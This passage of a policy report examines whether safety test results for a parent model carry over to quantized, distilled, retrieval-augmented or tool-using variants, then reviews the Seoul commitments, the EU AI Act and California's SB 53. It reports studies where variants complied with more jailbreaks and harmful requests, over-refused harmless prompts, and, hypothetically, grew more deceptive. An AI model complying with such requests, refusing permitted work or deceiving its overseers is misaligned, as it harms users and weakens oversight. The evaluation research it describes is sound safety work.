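Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that safety behaviour shifted in both directions. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing danger. In a different test, designed to weaken refusals, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either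 test.

To find the cause, Kaya made other small changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors. When Kaya shuffled the errors or replaced them with random noise, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the errors' signs also reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, so knowing that a phone runs a 4-bit model isn't enough to predict whether the model refuses more or less often than the original.

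This could explain why the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 23 points less often than the original. Kaya's main 4-bit copy, however, complied less often with jailbreaks, and an AWQ copy didn't reproduce that shift. The studies also used different compression software and requests. Their results for Q4_K_M agree much better, since Kaya found no shift in either model tested in that format.

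Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared abilities and safeguards in Qwen3-4B, mostly with 300 questions per test. When the model was quantized to 4 bits, its accuracy on general academic questions fell from 71.64% to 67.25%. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 14.67% to 19.00%, and the share of deceptive requests from 42.67% to 53.67%. The rise for harmful requests is 13 out of 300 and could easily be chance, but the rise for deceptive requests is harder to attribute to chance. When quantized with AWQ, the same model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original.

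Severe compression can also produce misleading safety scores. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, seemed to fulfill 77.56% of harmful requests when compressed to 4 bits, up from 56.67%. But 42% of its answers were too repetitive to count as coherent, and its success rate on programming tasks fell from 41% to 9%, so some of the apparent compliance was probably gibberish.

These results support the assumption that a quantized copy is roughly as capable as its parent or weaker, but not the assumption that it refuses the same requests.

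### Distillation

A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, doesn't necessarily learn when to refuse. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers used distillation to teach harmless tasks to models that already had safety training. The models became better at the tasks but complied with more harmful requests. The template, the fixed text placed around each training example, affected how much safety the models lost.

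A medical experiment gave a similar result. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), the student model gave unsafe answers to 23 of 50 harmful prompts before training and 43 afterward. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 33, so there wasn't much good behavior to copy. But the student ended up worse than the teacher, so the teacher's test result would have understated how unsafe the student was.

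Distillation can also make a model more cautious. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. In the hardest privacy test, the distilled models leaked information in 49.70% of cases, compared with 96.53% for the chat models. But they also refused 32.00% of harmless prompts in an ethics test, compared with 0.52% for the chat models.

A developer can deliberately distill safety behavior from one model (the teacher) into another (the student). *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned its safety behavior without learning to refuse harmless requests. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), however, differences in safety between teachers and students remained even when safety was the aim. The choice of teacher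 also matters, because a weak one could reduce a student's general usefulness by about half.

### Retrieval

Search and Workspace give a model documents along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested how this affects safeguards by putting 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Adding the paragraphs raised Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%. The behavior of eight of the 11 models changed markedly, mostly for the worse.

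The documents rarely contained the harmful answer. Even when the documents were safe, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. Models sometimes used harmless information from the documents in a harmful way, and sometimes added their own knowledge that they would not have given without the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the instruction to summarize sources differs too much from the situations in the models' safety training.

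The effect can also occur in closed models. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% with no documents to 11.4% with safe documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed, going from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Google's open Gemma-7B looked slightly safer when given safe documents, but probably because it was poor at using them. In a separate test, it refused 22.2% of harmless questions and answered only 42.5% correctly. A later version that used documents better might lose that apparent safety.

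*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes by asking five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did with no documents, or less often. Phi-4-14B did so slightly more often, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe.

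This partly conflicts with the results of An and colleagues, who found large increases in most of their models when the documents were safe. The newer study used different models, questions and safety judges, and its researchers chose the documents themselves rather than using a search system. Both studies show that a model's refusal rate without documents is a poor predictor of its rate with them.

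Retrieval also makes a model more capable. Gemma-3-12B answered 5.3% of harmless questions correctly without documents and 90.1% when given documents containing the answer. Its accuracy on the harmful questions rose from 25.7% to 74.9%. Since all those answers were on Wikipedia, this isn't evidence of serious help with a weapon. A model that combined facts from many specialist papers could give much more help, but the experiment didn't test that.

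Old jailbreak tests can make a changed model look safer than it is. An and colleagues found that attack prompts which worked without retrieval failed when the model was also given retrieved documents. Attacks had to take the documents into account to work better. Google's researchers similarly needed new prompt injections to assess Gemini 2.5 fairly.

### Tools and running time

A model can comply more with harmful requests when it fetches a web page with a tool than when the same page is pasted into the prompt. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) compared the two methods in eight open models, using 1,405 real web pages on topics related to harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how far each answer complied, from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average was 2.47 when the page was pasted and 2.66 when the model fetched it.

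That difference is small, and it was reversed in three of the eight models. Timing had a more consistent effect. When a model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request, the average fell to 2.44, and the drop was significant in seven of the eight models. A model may be more likely to finish a task it has already started. Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised compliance by about 25% on average compared with no page.

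In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), models refused less often on four benchmarks when they had access to Wikipedia or web search. Adding safety instructions to the prompt only partly reversed this drop in most cases.

Tools also let a model keep working, so its capability depends partly on how much computing time a tester allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that tests with a low computing limit can miss abilities that appear only with a higher one. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks as their limit rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), though the gains became smaller.

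The effect of higher spending differs between kinds of cyber work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recorded complete runs and calculated how each model would have scored if it had stopped earlier. On Cybench, a set of offensive security challenges, success rose with the amount spent. On a test of attack investigation, higher spending did not meaningfully improve results, often because the model had already missed the important clue.

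More time doesn't always help with hard tasks either. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents trying to improve other models made most of their gains on easier tasks in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, they mostly used extra tokens to refine a strategy that wasn't good enough. This is consistent with the results on offensive challenges, because extra time helps a model that can retry after seeing an attempt fail much more than one that needs an idea it doesn't have.

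### Capability and safeguard results side by side

The table gives the main comparison from each of the larger studies. A dash means that the comparison didn't include that kind of outcome.

| Change | Study | Capability outcome | Safeguard outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues | — | GPT-3.5 Turbo: worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% |
| Harmless fine-tuning | *SafeGene* | 90.06% accuracy on the new tasks | Successful attacks rose from 32.21% to 39.91% |
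| Worst-case fine-tuning | Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology and cybersecurity | — |
| Quantization | Kadadekar | Text quality held or rose in nine risky cases | Refusals fell by 12 to 68 points in those cases |
| Quantization | Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B: academic accuracy fell from 71.64% to 67.25% | Deceptive requests fulfilled rose from 42.67% to 53.67% |
| Quantization | Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B: small loss on a measure of text prediction | Compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8% |
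| Distillation | *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* | Students improved at the tasks | Students complied with more harmful requests |
| Retrieval | An and colleagues | — | Llama-3-8B: unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% |
| Retrieval | Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Gemma-3-12B: accuracy on harmless questions rose from 5.3% to 90.1% | All five models were least safe when the documents held the answer |
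| Fetching with a tool instead of pasting | Nawal and colleagues | — | Average compliance score rose from 2.47 to 2.66 |
| Larger budget | *Beyond Success Rate* | Offensive success rose; defensive success didn't clearly rise | — |

Only one row concerns how capable a model could become in biology or cyber attacks after further training. Most of the other capability figures come from harmless tasks, so they're weak evidence about the abilities that CCLs cover.

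### From open models to Google's variants

Unlike the people who ran these experiments, Google has the original safety data, can train all the weights, and can mix safety examples into every later stage of training. Most of the fine-tuning studies imitate a customer who takes a finished model and trains it on ordinary task data. The models they test are also small and often old. A large drop in refusals in a one-billion-weight Llama model therefore doesn't show how large the drop would be in a Search version of Gemini.

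Adding safety examples to the training data helps, but it may not fully restore the model's original behavior. Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca training for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each case, the share of worst-rated answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. They used public examples and a simple training method, so Google could probably do better. But safeguards have shifted even between models Google trained itself, as when multilingual content safety declined in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

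The quantization results probably apply more directly to Gemini Nano, because rounding changes the weights after safety training. Google could reduce the effect by training the model with the rounding in place, or by repairing the model afterward. Kaya's results suggest Google would still need to check each finished build.

The retrieval studies show why testing a model without documents can't establish how often Search or Workspace gives unsafe answers. The studies can't establish that rate either, because they tested models without the filters that Google puts around Gemini in its products.

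### Tests that would justify carry-over

The simplest evidence would come from running the same tests on the parent model and the variant, with the same requests, running time and judge. The choice of judge can affect the result as much as the choice of model. In one of Kaya's tests, an automatic judge rated 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers harmful, while a human rated 38.3% harmful. If Google used a different judge for each version, it could mistake a difference between judges for a difference between models.

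Google should also test a change unlikely to matter. Kaya used 8-bit copies, whose rounding errors are tiny. The judged result still differed for 3% to 10% of prompts in the test designed to weaken refusals, but changes in one direction roughly balanced those in the other. A few surprising answers from a product model are therefore poor evidence of a general shift.

Before testing, Google would need to state how large a difference it wants to detect, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. Kaya therefore counted two versions as equivalent only if the plausible range for the difference lay within 5 points either way. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied with jailbreaks 3.8 points more often than the original, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 7.5 points. This difference wasn't significant after Kaya corrected for running several tests, but the versions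 didn't count as equivalent either, because the range extended beyond 5 points.

Google's newer cyber test has too few challenges to reliably detect a small improvement in a variant of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges, so a variant would have to solve at least five to show an improvement by the usual 5% standard. This calculation treats the challenges as a random sample of similar attacks. If the two models were equally capable, any challenge that only one of them solved would be equally likely to go to either. The chance that all such challenges went to the variant would be 1 in 16 (6.3%) if there were four, and 1 in 32 (3.1%) if there were five.

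| Variant's true success rate on such attacks | Chance that it solves none of 13 | Chance that it solves five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 1% | 35% |
| 50% | Almost 0% | 87% |

A variant that could carry out 30% of such attacks would be far more dangerous than a parent that could carry out almost none, yet the comparison would miss the improvement about two times in three. A second score of 0 out of 13 would be reassuring, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The older set of 12 hard challenges is even less useful for this comparison, because the variant could solve at most one more than its parent, and a gain that small could be due to chance.

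In practice, Google's experts wouldn't wait for five successes, because one completed attack would show that the variant can do something its parent didn't. The small sample mainly weakens the claim that nothing has changed. Repeated attempts give more information about those 13 challenges but don't test any new ones.

The calculation uses exact probabilities because the usual bell-curve approximation is unreliable for so few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the approximation for fewer than a few hundred tasks. Google would need roughly 160 independent tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, or often fewer if it tests both models on the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to plan such comparisons. Writing 160 realistic network attacks would be expensive, but Google could combine many shorter tasks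 with a few complete attacks. Adding tasks to refusal tests would cost much less.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a safety card template that recommends at least a spot check after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor. Under the template, developers also mark which parts of the original card still hold. A spot check could reveal a large drop in refusals, but it would be too small to show that two versions are equivalent.

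Google would also have to test the complete product, with its instructions, documents, tools and filters. It could send the same harmful requests to the model alone, the model with retrieval, and the finished product to see which part caused a change. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of use, but they encouraged researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results. For capability tests, Google should let the model work for at least as long as the product's most expensive plan allows.

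## What public commitments and laws require for modified models

Comparing a parent model with its variant would be good evidence, but Google may not be required to provide such a comparison. That depends on Google's public pledges, a European code of practice it signed, and a California law that took effect in January 2026. Each has its own criteria for when a changed model needs attention. They also involve separate duties to assess a model, report to an authority, and publish the results.

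### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other organizations made voluntary commitments about their most advanced AI. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier "models or systems" throughout the AI lifecycle, including before deployment (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived by AGORA, 2024). These assessments should consider what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and the context in which the company deploys it.

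A model combined with search tools, instructions and filters is a system, so Google couldn't ignore AI Mode just because its weights were unchanged. But the commitments contain no rule for modified models and no threshold for how much change requires a new test. Google could therefore keep its promise by relying on the parent model's results and considering separately what Search adds.

The commitments apply only to models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Google's own definition of a frontier model also includes models that come near the capabilities of Google's best. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode since November 2026, scored 10 points below Gemini 4 Neon on the Artificial Analysis index. Read literally, the commitments might not cover Hydrogen even before any customization, and Gemini Nano is far outside their scope.

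The companies also promised "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They set no deadline and didn't promise a report for each model or version.

### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free, without publishing anything about its safety tests. Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered this an "experimental" release, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI.

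Critics considered this a broken promise. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed to the Seoul commitments and two earlier pledges. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Later that year it committed to a G7 code of conduct that also included public reporting. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

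Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, three weeks after the model's release. A spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

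The Seoul commitments only partly support the critics' complaint about timing. They call for an assessment before deployment, which Google says it carried out, but set no date for publishing the results. Even PauseAI accuses Google of violating only "the spirit" of that promise. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. The companies promised to explain how governments and others take part in their risk assessments, but in April Google didn't answer direct questions about whether government institutes had tested the model.

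The dispute matters for product variants because Google often introduces product features as experiments, as it did with AI Mode. If an experimental label postpones publication, Google could replace a Search model before its documents were due. The lawmakers wanted Google to close this gap by defining deployment as the point when the public gains access. Google's current definition of external deployment already includes private releases to outsiders, but it determines when Google assesses a model rather than when it publishes the results.

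Google also wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family’s release", with additional reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, worried that Google might stop releasing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which he warned can behave very differently from the model they came from. Google has since published some separate model cards, but its index still has none for a Search version.

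### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, among other duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

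Unlike Google's framework, the Act deals directly with models inside a company's own products. Under its recitals, a provider that puts a system containing its own model on the market has also put the model on the market. Google therefore can't avoid these duties by offering a model only through Search.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treated a model that its original provider trains further as the same model. If Google trained a version of Gemini for Search, it would therefore normally still be the same model, and Google would need to keep its risk assessment and documents up to date. Another company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That threshold is for other companies, so it doesn't exempt Google's own smaller modifications.

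Google signed the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories should manage these risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development after a model reaches the market. They send Model Reports to the Commission's AI Office, and must update a report if they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Possible causes include further training, additional tools, more computing time per answer, and a material change in how products use the model.

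This covers more than Google's two conditions for a new capability assessment. If a Search team gave a model much better research tools, or a browser team let it act in users' accounts, the AI Office might need an updated report even though nobody had retrained the model. Small changes to tone or layout wouldn't require one.

The Code also allows a form of carry-over for "similarly safe or safer models". The company compares the new model with a reference model that it knows well and has generally assessed in full for risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference in the new model's abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

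Google's argument for Gemini 3 Flash, that a stronger model's results can cover a less capable one, nearly meets this test but leaves out tendencies and safeguards. The argument for Gemini 3.8 Flash fits less well, because "no material increase" can allow a larger gain than a negligible margin of error would. A Search version's tools and refusals would also have to meet the test. If the version qualified, Google could meet the Code's requirements for it without outside evaluations or a published summary of the Model Report.

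Nano probably falls below the threshold for systemic risk. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per parameter for each token of training data. By that estimate, training a model with 4.5 billion effective parameters, as in Gemma 4 E4B, on 15 trillion tokens (an invented figure) would take about 4 × 10²³ calculations, or 4% of the threshold. That is above 10²³, the Commission's rough guide for when a model counts as general-purpose, so the basic documentation duties could apply.

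These duties began in August 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. The Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

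### California's rule on substantial modifications

California regulates frontier AI through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The Governor of California (2025) announced the signing on 29 September in a notice that listed Google among the large technology companies based in the state.

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. If a Gemini model exceeds the threshold, a Search version trained from it does too. If the original model is just below the threshold, training for Search could push the new version above it.

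Nano is very unlikely to qualify. The model in the example above used about 1/250 of the computing required. Even if Google distilled Nano from a much larger model, the larger model's training probably wouldn't count, because SB 53 counts changes that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", which doesn't naturally describe training new weights on another model's answers. The original training would more likely count for a large model that engineers only quantized, because its weights still come from that training.

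California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new laws may then be needed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill's approach "very light-touch". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, so the law could eventually cover a small but dangerous model.

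A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one it already offers. For a developer of Google's size, the report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It must also list the model's languages, types of output and intended uses. A model card that contains this information is enough.

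For models above the threshold, this resolves much of the timing dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would struggle to use that exception for a free release to everyone, even one it called experimental.

The same rule may apply to Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, whose cards were still missing from Google DeepMind's index in late November 2026. If they are frontier models under SB 53, Google had to publish the required information in that index or elsewhere on its website by the day it deployed them.

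SB 53 lets each large developer decide what "substantially modified" means, but the developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides when a change is large enough to require a new report. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google writes that it determines "whether a substantial modification has been made" and whether a new capability assessment is needed. It then gives the two conditions on capability gains and accepted risk. The wording doesn't make clear whether those conditions define a substantial modification or determine only whether Google repeats the full assessment.

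On the first reading, a Search version with weaker refusals but no gain in capability would not be substantially modified, however much its behavior had changed. On the second reading, Google hasn't explained what counts as a substantial modification. Since California requires the report to cover things like intended uses and types of output, the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified" in its law could well be broader than Google's. The law also states that courts should interpret it liberally to serve its purposes. Google could remove the doubt by defining the term separately from its test for new assessments.

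Even if a Search version needs a new transparency report, SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test. Google has to summarize the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If that framework allows Google to rely on a parent model's results, Google can explain in the report that it did so.

The definition of catastrophic risk also matters for Search. It includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a weapon. But it excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form outside AI models. This exclusion would probably cover an answer that repeats one public web page. It's less clear whether it would cover instructions that AI Mode assembled from dozens of papers, because there may be no single source with similar content.

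### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law on frontier AI takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which explains the California law, was written while New York was still considering its own bill. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 specifically included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing, so it could have covered a distilled model whose own training was well below the usual computing threshold.

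Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The 2025 wording is therefore not a reliable guide to what Google will have to do for Nano in 2027. Even under that wording, a phone model might have fallen below the $5 million threshold, depending on how much computing Google used to distill it.

### Google's framework as a legal document

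Google seems to have no separate document explaining how it complies with these laws. frontierrisk noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both published one, and tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep a single framework. Anthropic uses a compliance framework for SB 53 and similar rules and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Google's framework doesn't mention Search, Workspace, Chrome or Nano, so it doesn't show how the company applies either its own test or the legal ones to particular variants.

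In answers to a transparency questionnaire from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, Google mentions a risk map that helps identify the most relevant risks "for a given launch". This map could be a good place to record whether a product changes the model's weights or tools. But Google describes the Frontier Safety Framework separately and doesn't explain how the map would lead to a dangerous-capability test.

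Since SB 53 took effect, a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. If Google retrained a frontier model for Search and skipped the capability check it promises for later versions, the attorney general could have a case. If Google ran that check but no early warning evaluations, there would probably be no case, because Google says in its framework only that it "may" run them. Google therefore has a reason to be careful about promising more.

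A company that materially modifies its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In version 3.1, Google added a second condition for reassessing later models. If that change counts as material, the general wording of the change log wouldn't be enough to justify it.

That condition closely resembles the European Code's rule for updating Model Reports, since both concern changes that undermine the reasons for accepting a model's risks. Google may have added it to align its framework with the Code. But Google applies the condition only when a model's capability or performance has also improved, while the Code also covers changes in tendencies and use. A fine-tuned assistant that became more deceptive but no more capable could therefore require an updated report in Europe but no new capability assessment under Google's framework.

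The table separates the duties that apply to Google now.

| Source of the duty | What Google must assess | What it must report to an authority | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Frontier models or systems, before deployment and throughout their lifecycle | More detailed information, as appropriate | How it carries out the commitments, with no deadline |
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risks, with further assessment after certain changes | Model Reports, updates and serious incidents | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, with an exception for similarly safe or safer models |
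| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, using its own framework | Risks from internal use and critical safety incidents | Its framework, plus a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Google's framework | Later versions that meet both conditions | Information about unmitigated, material risks at a CCL, as an aim | No promised report on its decision about a later version |

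Under California's reporting rules, Google wouldn't normally have to tell the state about a new Search variant. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Neither duty requires Google to tell the state why it decided that a modified model needs no new public report.

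An employee could still report a violation. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law and report it to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. A safety tester who believed that Google had wrongly treated a retrained Search model as unchanged could use either route, and would have access to test results that outsiders may never see.
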